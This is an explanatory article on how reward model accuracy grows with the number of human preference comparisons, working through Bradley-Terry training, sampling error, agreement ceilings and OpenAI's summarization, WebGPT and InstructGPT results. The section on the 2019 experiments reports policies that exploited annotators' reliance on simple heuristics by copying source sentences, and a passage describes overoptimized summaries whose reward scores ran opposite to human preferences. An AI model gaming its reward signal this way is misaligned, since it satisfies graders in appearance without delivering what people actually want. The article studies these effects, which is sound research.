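# How reward model accuracy grows with the number of human comparisons

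## How a reward model learns from comparisons and how its accuracy is measured

A reward model is a language model trained to give responses numerical scores that match human judgements of quality. Some papers call it a "preference model". It learns from comparisons, in which a person looks at two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Reward models are a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train assistants such as ChatGPT. A language model in training produces far more responses than people could grade, so developers train a reward model on a limited number of comparisons and use its scores in place of human grades.

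Comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so a developer who has 50,000 of them would like to know how much another 50,000 would improve the reward model. Researchers usually measure this by accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons (ones not used in training) in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that the human preferred. Random guessing gets 50%. Published measurements date from 2019, when OpenAI ran its experiments, to 2026. The gains are often small, so the way researchers measure accuracy and the size of the error matter.

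### How a comparison becomes a score

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected comparisons of short summaries of Reddit posts. The summaries of each post came from several sources, including the policy (the language model being trained), an earlier version of it and the post's author. Paid annotators first noted what they took each summary to mean without seeing the post, then rated on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other.

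To collect comparisons faster for InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine responses at once (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so each ranking yields 6 to 36. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, current to 2026, describes interfaces in which the annotator chats with the model and chooses between two replies, typically on a scale of five or eight steps. Developers often record only which reply won and discard how strongly the annotator preferred it. Both replies may be wrong, in which case the comparison still records which is less bad.

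To build the reward model, developers take a language model that can already do the task and swap its last layer, which predicts the next word, for one that outputs a single number, r. They connect these numbers to human choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams from the results of their matches:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

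With a score gap of 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.368), a 73% chance that a human prefers A. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 0 gives 50%. Only the gap affects the prediction, so adding 10 to every score changes no predictions. This let Stiennon and colleagues shift their scores after training so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

Training adjusts the model's weights so that the choices people actually made become likely under the formula. The loss for one comparison is

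loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model scores A one unit above B, which means it predicts a 0.73 probability that an annotator will choose A. If the annotator chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the annotator chooses B, it is −ln 0.27, about 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to the score gap equals, in size, the probability the model gave to the option the annotator didn't choose. A choice of B therefore pushes the scores together with a strength of 0.73, while a choice of A pushes them apart with a strength of 0.27. If 73 in 100 annotators would choose A, these pushes cancel on average at a gap of 1, so the scores settle where the predicted share matches the human share.

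*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) lists the formula's assumptions about annotators, which the early RLHF papers did not spell out. The formula assumes that each response has a fixed true value, and that each annotator adds a personal bias to that value and picks the response with the higher total. It also assumes that the difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses follows a logistic distribution across annotators. If that difference follows a normal distribution instead, the result is Thurstone's model, another classical model.

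Sun and colleagues also point out that reward modelling has few comparisons per response. A public chatbot leaderboard can use the same formula to rank 130 models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, and each model appears in about 26,000 of them. In reward modelling, a response usually appears in only one comparison, so N responses give about N/2 comparisons, far too few to estimate the value of each response separately. The reward model avoids this problem by learning a function that computes a score from features of the prompt and response, so it can also score responses that no human has compared. More comparisons help by making the estimate of that function more precise.

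### Accuracy and its sampling error

Accuracy doesn't depend on how far apart the two scores are. A reward model that scores the preferred response 0.01 higher than the other gets the same credit as one that scores it 5 higher. Sun and colleagues argue that a developer picking the best of several responses needs only the right ranking, so any change to the scores that preserves the ranking doesn't affect the choice. Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, so accuracy is a less complete guide there.

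Because a test set is a sample, an accuracy A measured on N independent comparisons has a standard error of √(A(1−A)/N). At 63% accuracy on 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is √(0.63 × 0.37 / 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 60% to 66%. Many of the gains that papers report from additional data are smaller than 1.5 points. Reducing the standard error to half a point takes more than 9,000 test comparisons.

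This formula overstates the uncertainty when researchers compare the accuracy of two reward models on the same test set, because an unusually hard set lowers both results. The standard error of the difference is then roughly √(d/N), where d is the fraction of test comparisons on which the two models pick different winners. If they differ on 10% of 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is 1.0 point, compared with 2.2 points if each model has a separate test set. But the formula understates the uncertainty when many test comparisons come from one prompt. Ouyang and colleagues found that comparisons from a single ranking are very correlated, so 36 of them carry much less information than 36 comparisons of unrelated responses.

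Accuracy also depends on which comparisons are in the test set. Stiennon and colleagues chose among their reward models using a validation set that excluded the less confident judgements. They set a confidence threshold for each annotator so that judgements above it would match the researchers' own about 80% of the time. Such a set has fewer close calls, so almost any reward model will score higher on it. An accuracy of 72% in one paper and 65% in another is therefore weak evidence that the first reward model is better. Differences within one paper, where the test set stays fixed while the training data grow, are much more informative.

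### The log-linear form

Researchers usually plot accuracy against the number of training comparisons on a logarithmic axis, on which every doubling has the same width. A straight line on that plot has the equation

A(n) = a + b·log2(n)

where n is the number of comparisons and b is the gain per doubling, the points of accuracy that come with twice the data. The constant a is formally the accuracy at n = 1, which is far outside the range of any experiment and means little by itself.

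The slope of this curve is b/(n ln 2), so the accuracy gained from one more comparison is inversely proportional to the number already collected. In the following invented example, b is 1 and accuracy at 8,000 comparisons is 65%.

| Comparisons | Accuracy | Extra comparisons for the next point | Gain from 1,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 65% | 8,000 | 0.17 points |
| 16,000 | 66% | 16,000 | 0.09 points |
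| 32,000 | 67% | 32,000 | 0.04 points |
| 64,000 | 68% | 64,000 | 0.02 points |

On a log-linear curve, each additional comparison adds less accuracy than the one before, but the curve never levels off. At a plateau, by contrast, further doublings add no measurable accuracy, so b has dropped to about zero. A developer whose curve is still log-linear may stop buying comparisons because the next point of accuracy costs too much, given b and the price of a comparison. That decision is not evidence that more data would have stopped helping.

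Whether a gain is measurable under that definition depends on the size of the test set. With b = 1 and 1,000 test comparisons, a doubling adds less than one standard error, so measured accuracy can easily stay flat or even dip between two neighbouring points when the true curve is perfectly log-linear. To establish a plateau, a researcher needs a test set of many thousands of comparisons, or several doublings in a row without a gain.

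### The agreement ceiling

Accuracy cannot keep rising log-linearly forever, if only because people disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that pairs of their annotators chose the same response 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. The highest accuracy a reward model could reach on labels from those annotators, called the agreement ceiling, can be well above 72.6%.

For one pair of responses, let m be the share of annotators who prefer the more popular one, so m lies between ½ and 1. The best possible reward model always picks the popular response, so it matches a randomly chosen annotator with probability m. Two random annotators agree with probability m² + (1−m)², because they either both pick the popular response or both pick the other. Averaged over all pairs, the agreement rate A is the mean of m² + (1−m)², and the ceiling C on the reward model's accuracy is the mean of m.

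The lower limit on C follows from subtracting one from the other. The difference m − [m² + (1−m)²] equals (2m−1)(1−m), and neither factor can be negative, so A ≤ C. For the upper limit, rewrite m² + (1−m)² as (1 + (2m−1)²)/2. Then 2A−1 is the mean of (2m−1)², while 2C−1 is the mean of 2m−1. The mean of a square is at least the square of the mean, so 2A−1 ≥ (2C−1)², and therefore

A ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2A−1)) / 2

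With A = 72.6%, the square root is 0.672, and the ceiling is somewhere between 72.6% and 83.6%. An error of 1.5 points in A in either direction would move the upper limit to 82.5% or 84.7%.

Cover and Hart found the inequality in 1967 for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar known case. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, gave short proofs without their restrictions on the data. With unlimited data, the copied label is effectively a second annotator's label for the same case, so the classifier's error rate equals the rate at which two annotators disagree. Devroye proved that this rate is at most 2R(1−R), where R is the error of the best possible classifier. Setting R = 1−C gives the upper limit on the ceiling.

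If two annotators agree on 72.6% of pairs, the highest accuracy a reward model can reach in predicting one annotator's choices depends on how the disagreement is distributed. If annotators all agree on 45.2% of pairs and split evenly on the other 54.8%, the ceiling is 72.6%, because the best model gets the clear pairs right and half of the others. If every pair splits annotators 83.6 to 16.4, the ceiling is 83.6%. Disagreement then consists of individual errors, which a model can average out over many comparisons. Mixtures fall in between. For example, if half the pairs split annotators 95 to 5 and the other half 65 to 35, agreement is 72.5% and the ceiling is 80%.

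Figures from Stiennon and colleagues help to place real annotators in this range. The researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and about 80% on the easiest, so pairs are not all equally noisy. A single annotator matched the researchers 72% of the time, and a majority vote of three matched them 77% of the time. If toss-ups had caused all the disagreement, voting would not have helped and the figure would have stayed at 72%. If every pair had been equally noisy, and researchers judged as annotators do, it would have risen to about 78%. The actual figure is much closer to the second case, which suggests a ceiling well above the agreement rate, though it comes from one subset of one dataset and has no error bar.

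Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed by simulation that a model can match annotators better than they match each other. Two simulated annotators labelled cases at random, with probabilities that followed a logistic curve, and a simple statistical model learned from 1,000 of their labels. Over 100 runs, the annotators matched each other with an F1 score (a measure close to accuracy in this set-up) of 0.58, while the model matched them with 0.67. When annotators agree 58% of the time, the formula allows a model to match them up to 70% of the time. The model did better because it always gave the more likely label, while the annotators sometimes gave the less likely one. It kept this advantage when the two annotators had different thresholds, but lost it when the researchers withheld a variable that weighed heavily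 enough in the annotators' decisions. Real reward models presumably always lack some such variable, so they are unlikely to reach C.

Accuracy is still low when agreement is low. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a case where label certainty falls to 0.6. Any classifier, human or machine, then has an expected accuracy of 60%, and a score above 80% on 100 or more cases is almost impossible. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) gives a related bound on the annotators' own accuracy against a true answer that nobody observes. If there are many annotators and they tend to be right on the same cases, their average accuracy can be at most about the square root of the agreement rate A, which is 85% when A = 72.6%.

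The width of the range matters a great deal when deciding whether to buy more data. Suppose a reward model has 72% accuracy after 64,000 comparisons and gains one point per doubling. At that rate, it would reach a ceiling of 72.6% in less than one more doubling, but it would need a total of about 200 million comparisons to reach a ceiling of 83.6%.

### Two kinds of data curve

Researchers draw data curves in two ways, and the slopes are not strictly comparable. The first is to train a separate reward model on each of several subsets of the data. Stiennon and colleagues did this with 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, at seven model sizes from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. Each point on such a subset curve is a finished model, trained for one pass through its data while the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) declined on schedule. This method takes a lot of compute, and chance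 differences between runs add noise. Stiennon and colleagues found that results varied with the order of the data and the random starting weights of the new output layer. In reward modelling, they tried three to ten random seeds and kept the best.

The method that takes less compute is to test one model repeatedly during a single pass over the data. The model trains on each comparison only once, so its test accuracy after 10,000 comparisons is a rough estimate of what a model can learn from that many, and one training run produces the whole curve. However, every point before the last comes from a model that hasn't finished training. Its weights still fluctuate while the learning rate is high, and a run planned to end at 10,000 comparisons would probably have scored better there. This makes the early points too low and the curve too steep. A constant learning rate makes the points more comparable.

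Single-pass curves can also mislead if the model trains on comparisons in the order they were collected. Later comparisons may come from more practised annotators or a better policy, so the curve can mix the effect of more data with the effect of different data. Subset curves are better evidence of how much accuracy improves with each doubling of the data, if the subsets are random.

### When the policy moves away from the data

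All these accuracies were measured on test comparisons that resemble the training comparisons. Once developers train a policy to score well under the reward model, its responses change, and the reward model has to score text unlike anything annotators compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the resulting mismatch in prediction quality the reward-model generalization gap. For example, a reward model may learn from its training data that longer responses tend to win, and the policy may then write at lengths where that no longer holds. Stiennon and colleagues saw this mismatch in their summaries, which got better under light optimisation and then worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preferences.

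Collecting more comparisons of the original policy's responses does not solve this problem. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that even with an unlimited number, training generally does not produce the reward model that best fits the new policy's responses. This is because no reward model can match human judgement everywhere, and training favours a close fit where there is the most data. Their method gives more weight to the old comparisons whose responses the new policy would be likely to write. The direct solution is to collect comparisons of responses from the latest version of the policy. Lambert says developers assume these are the best training data, but annotators have to label each new round.

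## Summaries and web-researched answers: the first measured gains per doubling

OpenAI published three experiments between 2019 and 2021 that varied the amount of human feedback. The first measured only how good the trained policy was. The other two measured reward model accuracy, and their results differ on whether doubling the comparisons or doubling the size of the reward model improves it more.

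### 2019: policies trained on choices among four responses

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 on four tasks. Two were style tasks, in which the model had to continue a passage from a book with either positive, happy text or vividly descriptive text. The other two were to summarise Reddit posts and to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

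Annotators saw four responses to each prompt and picked the best one. This spread the work of reading the prompt over four responses instead of two. With r for the reward model's scores, the formula for the predicted choice is

P(b is chosen) = e^(r_b) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3) + e^(r_4))

With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. If one response scores one unit higher than three others that are tied, its predicted chance of being chosen is 2.72/5.72, or 48%, compared with 25% under random choice.

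A label of this kind carries more information than one comparison because it shows that the winner beats three other responses. But it doesn't rank those three, and all three results depend on one person's reading. So 5,000 labels are probably equivalent to somewhere between 5,000 and 15,000 comparisons.

On the style tasks, increasing the number of labels from 5,000 to 20,000 made almost no difference. The researchers had a policy trained on each amount continue 1,024 passages, and three annotators voted on each passage. Against the 20,000-label policy, the 5,000-label policy won 48% of the votes on positive sentiment and 47% on descriptiveness. The standard error with 1,024 passages is about 1.6 points, so 48% is indistinguishable from a tie and 47% is barely distinguishable from one. The 5,000-label policy won 88% and 86% against the original GPT-2, so most of the improvement came with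 the first 5,000 labels. Results got worse only with fewer labels than that, and the researchers attributed the poor result of one 2,500-label policy to chance in reinforcement learning.

Summarization required more labels, and the results were erratic. The table shows the share of articles for which annotators preferred the policy trained on 60,000 labels.

| Opponent of the 60,000-label policy | Reddit posts | News articles |
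|---|---|---|
| Policy with 30,000 labels | 40% | 62% |
| Policy with 15,000 labels | 79% | 47% |

On Reddit posts, the policy trained on 30,000 labels beat the one trained on 60,000. On news, 15,000 labels did at least as well as 60,000. The choice of test articles can't explain the 40% in the Reddit comparison, which is more than six standard errors from a tie. But each cell of the table compares only two training runs, and Ziegler and colleagues warn that runs vary considerably and are expensive to repeat with human annotators. They left error bars off their plot for the style tasks because they had no estimate of the variation between runs, which they considered the largest source of error. The 40% is therefore poor evidence about the effect of adding 30,000 labels, though it is good evidence that this 30,000-label policy was better than this 60,000-label one.

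The paper nonetheless reports significant returns to data up to 60,000 labels, based mainly on ROUGE, an automatic score for how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. The Reddit scores fit that claim, averaging 10.1, 11.0 and 11.2 for 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 labels. The news scores are 29.6, 27.0 and 28.7, so the policy with the fewest labels did best on news.

These policies also differed in more than the number of labels. For summaries, annotators judged fresh responses while the policy was still training, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during the run. A larger label count therefore included more labels on responses from a later policy. The additional labels may also have been worse, since the researchers found it hard to keep label quality high over long runs and often noticed a lapse only after training had finished. Because 5% of the queries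 went to five annotators each, 60,000 labels cover only about 50,000 different sets of responses.

### Annotators who rewarded copying

The policies trained with 60,000 labels mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Annotators preferred these summaries to the human-written references on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But they preferred the first three sentences of the source to the policies' summaries on 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles.

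The instructions told annotators to mark down invented information but didn't mention copying. Copied sentences are usually true, so copying was an easy way to satisfy the instructions. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that 26 of the copying policies' summaries were accurate on Reddit and 29 on news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. Copied text is also quick to check, and OpenAI's summary of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT-2*, acknowledges that the policies may have exploited annotators' reliance on simple heuristics.

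More labels would not have fixed this, and measuring reward model accuracy would not have revealed it. If annotators reward copying in the training set, they also reward it in the test set, so a reward model that has learned to favour copied sentences is scored as accurate.

In the same paper, two researchers picked the same summary out of four on 61% of Reddit posts, two annotators on 46%, and a researcher and an annotator on 38%. (The main text gives the 46% as agreement between researchers and annotators, but the appendix gives it as agreement among annotators.) A shortcut shared by the annotators could explain why they agreed with each other more often than with the researchers, but the 38% has a margin of error of 5 points either way, and the order was reversed on the sentiment task.

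### Why these results don't measure accuracy

Reward model training, reinforcement learning and a new round of human judgements separate the original labels from the votes on the finished policy, and each step adds noise. The training also penalises the policy for moving far from the original GPT-2, which limits how much it can gain from a better reward model. A reward model trained on 20,000 labels could be two points more accurate than one trained on 5,000 and still produce a policy that annotators can't distinguish from the one trained with the weaker model. The near-ties on style are therefore not evidence that reward model accuracy has plateaued.

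One of the 2019 experiments repeated its runs, using five random seeds per setting. Ziegler and colleagues replaced the annotators with a program that classifies product reviews as positive or negative, and trained a smaller GPT-2. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated labels, the policy did nearly as well as one trained with direct access to the classifier. When humans judged positive sentiment, 5,000 labels were enough, but that experiment measured success by how often people preferred one policy to another, while the simulation used the classifier's score.

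### 2020: 1.1 points per doubling on Reddit summaries

Stiennon and colleagues, including several of the 2019 researchers, wanted better labels. Annotators on the earlier project had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered average, according to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. The new team hired about 80 contractors, answered their questions in a shared chat room and tracked how often the contractors agreed with the researchers. Between training runs, the team collected large batches of comparisons, each between two summaries.

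Annotators now agreed with researchers much more closely. On summaries from one 1.3-billion-parameter model, they agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). Over the whole training set, annotators agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time and with each other 72% of the time. These figures are for choices between two options, where chance agreement is 50%, so they can't be compared directly with the 2019 figures, which are for four options.

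The seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, gained about 1.1 points of accuracy with each doubling of the comparisons and about 1.8 with each doubling of model size. Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons takes three doublings, which added about 3.3 points. Going from the smallest model to the largest takes a little over six doublings, which added about 11 points. At these rates, doubling a reward model's size raised its accuracy as much as training it on 3.1 times as many comparisons.

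The paper gives these slopes and a plot but doesn't list the accuracies behind them. It does list how often its two main reward models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, agreed with annotators on several other sets of comparisons. The larger model is 2.4 doublings bigger, so these figures allow a rough check of the slope for model size.

| Summaries compared | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | Gain per doubling of size | Another annotator |
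|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, from a 1.3-billion model that imitates human summaries | 65.8% | 70.8% | 2.1 points | 68.6% |
| Reddit, from a 6.7-billion model that imitates human summaries | 67.5% | 69.7% | 0.9 points | 70.8% |
| Reddit, from the 6.7-billion policy after reinforcement learning | 57.4% | 62.3% | 2.1 points | 60.4% |
| News articles | 62.4% | 66.5% | 1.7 points | 66.9% |

The average is 1.7 points per doubling, close to the reported 1.8. Each of the three Reddit gains is only two to three standard errors from zero, so the spread between 0.9 and 2.1 may well be noise. The paper's phrase "a ~1.8% increase" could mean 1.8 percentage points or 1.8% of the current accuracy, which is only about 1.2 points. The table fits the first reading better. No similar check exists for the 1.1 points per doubling of data.

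The last column helps check the paper's remark that the 6.7-billion-parameter model with all the data "begins approaching the accuracy of a single human". On all four sets, the model agreed with an annotator about as often as another annotator did, within the margin of error. Groups of at least three annotators did better, predicting an individual's choice 74.4%, 73.1% and 66.0% of the time on the three Reddit sets, although the last figure has a standard error of 7.6 points. The agreement ceiling can be well above the rate at which two annotators agree, so accuracy wasn't necessarily about to stop rising when it reached the level of one human.

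The 1.1-point figure depends partly on how the researchers assembled the smaller training sets. They had no systematic plan for which summaries to send to annotators and chose what seemed best at the time. The first 10,790 comparisons all involved summaries from a single early model. About 8,700 of the later ones compared two summaries from the same policy after reinforcement learning, the kind of pair on which annotators agree least. If the researchers took the subsets in order of collection and not at random, the larger subsets contained harder comparisons. The paper describes the subsets only as comparisons "from our dataset".

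Discarding lower-quality comparisons generally didn't make the reward model more accurate. Comparisons that annotators made with little confidence improved accuracy less than confident ones, but including them still helped. Leaving out the annotators who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either, so at this scale even poor comparisons were apparently worth keeping.

Later work supports the benefit of larger models more than the benefit of more data. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) rebuilt the whole procedure with Pythia, a family of open language models, and found that summary quality rose with model size. Its models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's released model with 1.3 billion.

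### 2021: 1.8 points per doubling on web-researched answers

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. Most questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model searched, followed links, saved quotations and wrote an answer of about a paragraph that cited them. Annotators compared two such answers, each with its own references.

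Each comparison here took annotators much more work than comparing two Reddit summaries. They rated how trustworthy the references were and marked each claim in the answer as supported or not, though most of these steps were optional 90% of the time. They then gave an overall verdict on a five-step scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Training used only this verdict and ignored the difference between "better" and "much better". Training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings as well did not significantly improve its accuracy.

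The middle step of the scale was "equally good", and the researchers kept these ties in the training data. They treated a tie as half a win for each answer, so that with a score gap of d between the two, the loss is

loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

The loss on a tie is smallest when the two scores are equal, at 0.69, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Training on a tie therefore pulls the two scores together, and a developer who discards ties loses this useful information. Ties also affect the agreement figures. If a tie against a clear preference counts as half an agreement, annotators matched each other 73% of the time and the researchers 74% of the time.

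The answers came from an ad hoc mix of models. Most had 175 billion parameters, but others were smaller, and they were trained with various combinations of methods and settings. The researchers used this mix because they had collected many comparisons to decide between versions of their system and didn't want to waste them. Of about 21,500 comparisons, they used 16,000 to train the final reward models and 5,500 for evaluation.

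Nakano and colleagues trained reward models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters on roughly 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 comparisons, the last being the full training set. They plotted the models' accuracy alongside that of a single human and a group of humans. Doubling the comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the parameters raised it by about 0.4. The researchers describe the trends for model size as noisier.

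At these rates, a developer would need a reward model about 23 times as large to match the gain from doubling the comparisons. On the Reddit summaries, a model less than twice as large would have been enough.

### Why data and model size changed places

The two experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Stiennon and colleagues | Nakano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training comparisons | 8,000 to 64,000 | about 2,000 to 16,000 |
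| Reward models | seven, 160 million to 13 billion parameters | three, 760 million to 175 billion parameters |
| Gain per doubling of data | 1.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Gain per doubling of size | 1.8 points | 0.4 points |
| Gain over the whole data range | 3.3 points | 5.4 points |
| Gain over the whole size range | about 11 points | about 3 points |
| Agreement between annotators | 72% | 73% |

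Noise is the only explanation that either paper directly supports, but it is probably too small to explain the difference. With 5,500 evaluation comparisons, the sampling error on an accuracy near 70% is about 0.6 points. If model size had raised accuracy as much in WebGPT as it did on summaries, the largest reward model would have beaten the smallest by 14 points, but the reported slope implies about 3. Differences between training runs add to the sampling error, but they would have to be very large to hide the other 11 points.

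Uneven tuning could distort the slope of 0.4 more. The researchers put less effort into tuning the two smaller models, which would normally make those models look worse and exaggerate the benefit of size. Correcting for this would make the slope even flatter. But the 175-billion-parameter reward model used a smaller batch size and a much lower learning rate than the others, and if these settings made it less accurate, the true slope was steeper than 0.4.

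The range of model sizes may account for part of the difference. Reward models can't keep gaining 1.8 points per doubling up to 175 billion parameters without reaching the agreement ceiling, so the slope should be flatter at the top of the range. But the two experiments overlap between 760 million and 13 billion parameters, which is about four doublings. Even if all of WebGPT's 3 points came from that range, the gain would be under 0.8 points per doubling, less than half of what Stiennon and colleagues found. The slopes in the shared range could be similar only if the 175-billion model did worse than the 13-billion one.

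The different ranges of data in the two experiments could plausibly explain the other half of the reversal. WebGPT's comparisons start at 2,000, where a reward model may still be learning the basics of the task, while the summary experiment starts at 8,000. If the gain per doubling shrinks as data accumulate, we would expect a larger gain early on (1.8 points) than later (1.1). The curve would then not be log-linear over the whole range from 2,000 to 64,000. The two experiments share only one doubling, from 8,000 to 16,000, and neither paper gives a separate gain for it. The different ranges also do little to explain why model size mattered so much less in WebGPT. Perhaps a large model needs more than 16,000 comparisons before its advantage shows, but Stiennon and colleagues report one slope for size across all their amounts of data and mention no such effect.

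The remaining difference is the task itself. Judging a long answer against its references is surely harder than judging a two-sentence summary, but how this should affect the slopes is less clear. A harder task might require more examples, which fits the results, or a more capable reward model, which doesn't. The agreement rates are similar, so the labels don't seem to have been much noisier. Nakano and colleagues argue that references make judgements more consistent and that this helps a model learn from less data, but they didn't test this by collecting comparisons without references.

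How the answers were sampled might matter too. When one answer comes from a weak model and the other from a strong one, the difference may be obvious enough for a small reward model to spot, in which case a larger one adds little. This is speculation, and the summary comparisons were also an unsystematic mix. Ties can't reverse the order of the two slopes if they count as half right whatever the reward model predicts, because they then shrink both slopes in the same proportion.

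The most plausible explanation is that WebGPT's data slope was steeper because its experiment covered an earlier part of the curve, that its size slope was flatter because its models were larger, and that something about the task or the training explains the remaining differences. Neither paper tests any of this. OpenAI has released both datasets, 64,832 comparisons of summaries and 19,578 of web-researched answers, so someone could train the same reward models on equal amounts of each, with several seeds. Until then, a developer with a new task can't assume from these two experiments that spending money on a larger reward model will improve accuracy more than spending the same amount on comparisons, or the reverse.

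## InstructGPT: counting prompts, pairs and annotators

In 2022 OpenAI extended reward modelling from single tasks to general instructions with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained largely on requests from the company's customers. Ouyang and colleagues describe the reward model's data in detail, but neither the main text nor the appendices on dataset sizes and reward model training report how accuracy changes with the number of comparisons, so the gain per doubling can't be calculated from the paper. The paper still offers useful evidence on how much a comparison is worth when it comes from a ranking, and on how well a reward model predicts the preferences of people who labelled none of its training data.

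Customers sent 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts in the training set, and annotators wrote the rest. About 40 contractors, hired after a screening test, ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. The final reward model has 6 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter model could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable and it needed far more compute, so the paper has no curve for model size either.

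### What 33,000 rankings are worth

At 6 to 36 comparisons per ranking, 33,000 prompts give between 198,000 and 1.19 million comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues don't report how many rankings had each length. The labelling instructions also encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, and these were dropped, so the true total could be well below the upper figure.

The comparisons from one ranking are not all independent, partly because some results follow from others. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, comparing A with C adds no information. Ranking four responses gives six comparisons. Six independent comparisons would have 64 possible outcomes, but four responses can be ranked in only 24 ways. A ranking of four therefore carries at most log2(24), or about 4.6 bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A ranking of nine carries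 at most 18.5 bits for its 36 comparisons, or about half a bit each.

Comparisons from the same ranking also share errors. Suppose an annotator estimates the quality of each of K responses with an independent error of variance s² and ranks them by estimated quality. The estimated gap between any two responses then has an error variance of 2s². If the annotator instead judged every pair separately, with independent errors of the same variance, combining all K(K−1)/2 judgements would reduce the error variance of each estimated gap to 4s²/K. Together, the separate judgements are K/2 times as informative as the ranking, so the ranking is worth K−1 separate judgements. This calculation is only a rough guide because it treats judgements as numerical estimates rather than wins and losses.

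| | Rankings of 4 | Rankings of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons per prompt | 6 | 36 |
| Maximum information per prompt | 4.6 bits | 18.5 bits |
| Equivalent independent comparisons per prompt | 3 | 8 |
| Comparisons from 33,000 prompts | 198,000 | 1.19 million |
| Equivalent independent comparisons from 33,000 prompts | 99,000 | 264,000 |

InstructGPT's dataset has between 99,000 and 1.19 million comparisons, depending on how they are counted. The two counts are 3.6 doublings apart, which corresponds to about 4 points of accuracy at the rate OpenAI measured on Reddit summaries. Anyone who plots InstructGPT alongside experiments with separately sampled pairs has to choose a count first.

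Ranking still uses annotators' time efficiently. An annotator who sees eight responses as four separate pairs has to read four prompts and provides four independent comparisons. An annotator who ranks eight responses to the same prompt reads only that prompt and provides the equivalent of about seven independent comparisons.

If the reward model's successes on m test comparisons from one prompt have a correlation of ρ, the comparisons count as only m/(1 + (m−1)ρ) independent ones when calculating the standard error. For example, if ρ were 0.1, 36 comparisons would count as 8. Prompts from the same customer may also be correlated. InstructGPT's validation set has 14,399 customer prompts, with an average of 28 per customer, so they come from only about 515 customers.

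### Overfitting in a single pass

Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset. The reward model overfitted within a single pass, learning peculiarities of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones. A response in a ranking of nine appears in eight comparisons, so after shuffling it can contribute to eight separate updates of the model's weights. This is much like training on the response eight times, and the reward model also got worse when the researchers trained it for several passes over the data.

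They solved the problem by keeping all comparisons from one prompt together in a batch and averaging their losses:

loss = −[2 / (K(K−1))] × Σ log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The sum runs over all the comparisons from the prompt. Each response now contributes to one update, and every prompt has the same total weight however many responses were ranked. The model also scores nine responses once each, whereas processing their 36 comparisons separately would take 72 scorings. Validation accuracy was "much improved", though the paper doesn't give a figure. The labels were the same in both cases, so accuracy depends on more than the number of comparisons.

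*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, tested the effect of forming more pairs from the same responses. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The researchers took 64,000 prompts with four responses each and formed 64,000, 180,000 or 383,000 pairs, the last being nearly all six possible pairs per prompt. Scores on three benchmarks fell slightly as the number of pairs grew, but adding new prompts improved the policy.

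### Predicting annotators outside the training group

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether reward models could predict the preferences of annotators whose labels they weren't trained on. They split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on the labels of four groups and tested them on the fifth, rotating the groups and using three random seeds. Accuracy was 72.4% (±0.4) on annotators from the training groups and 69.6% (±0.9) on the group left out.

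The reward models lost 2.8 points of accuracy on unfamiliar annotators but kept 19.6 of their 22.4 points above chance, so most of what they had learned was common to the whole team. Their 72.4% accuracy on familiar annotators almost matched the 72.6% rate at which two training annotators agreed, although the limit that annotator disagreement places on accuracy may be well above that.

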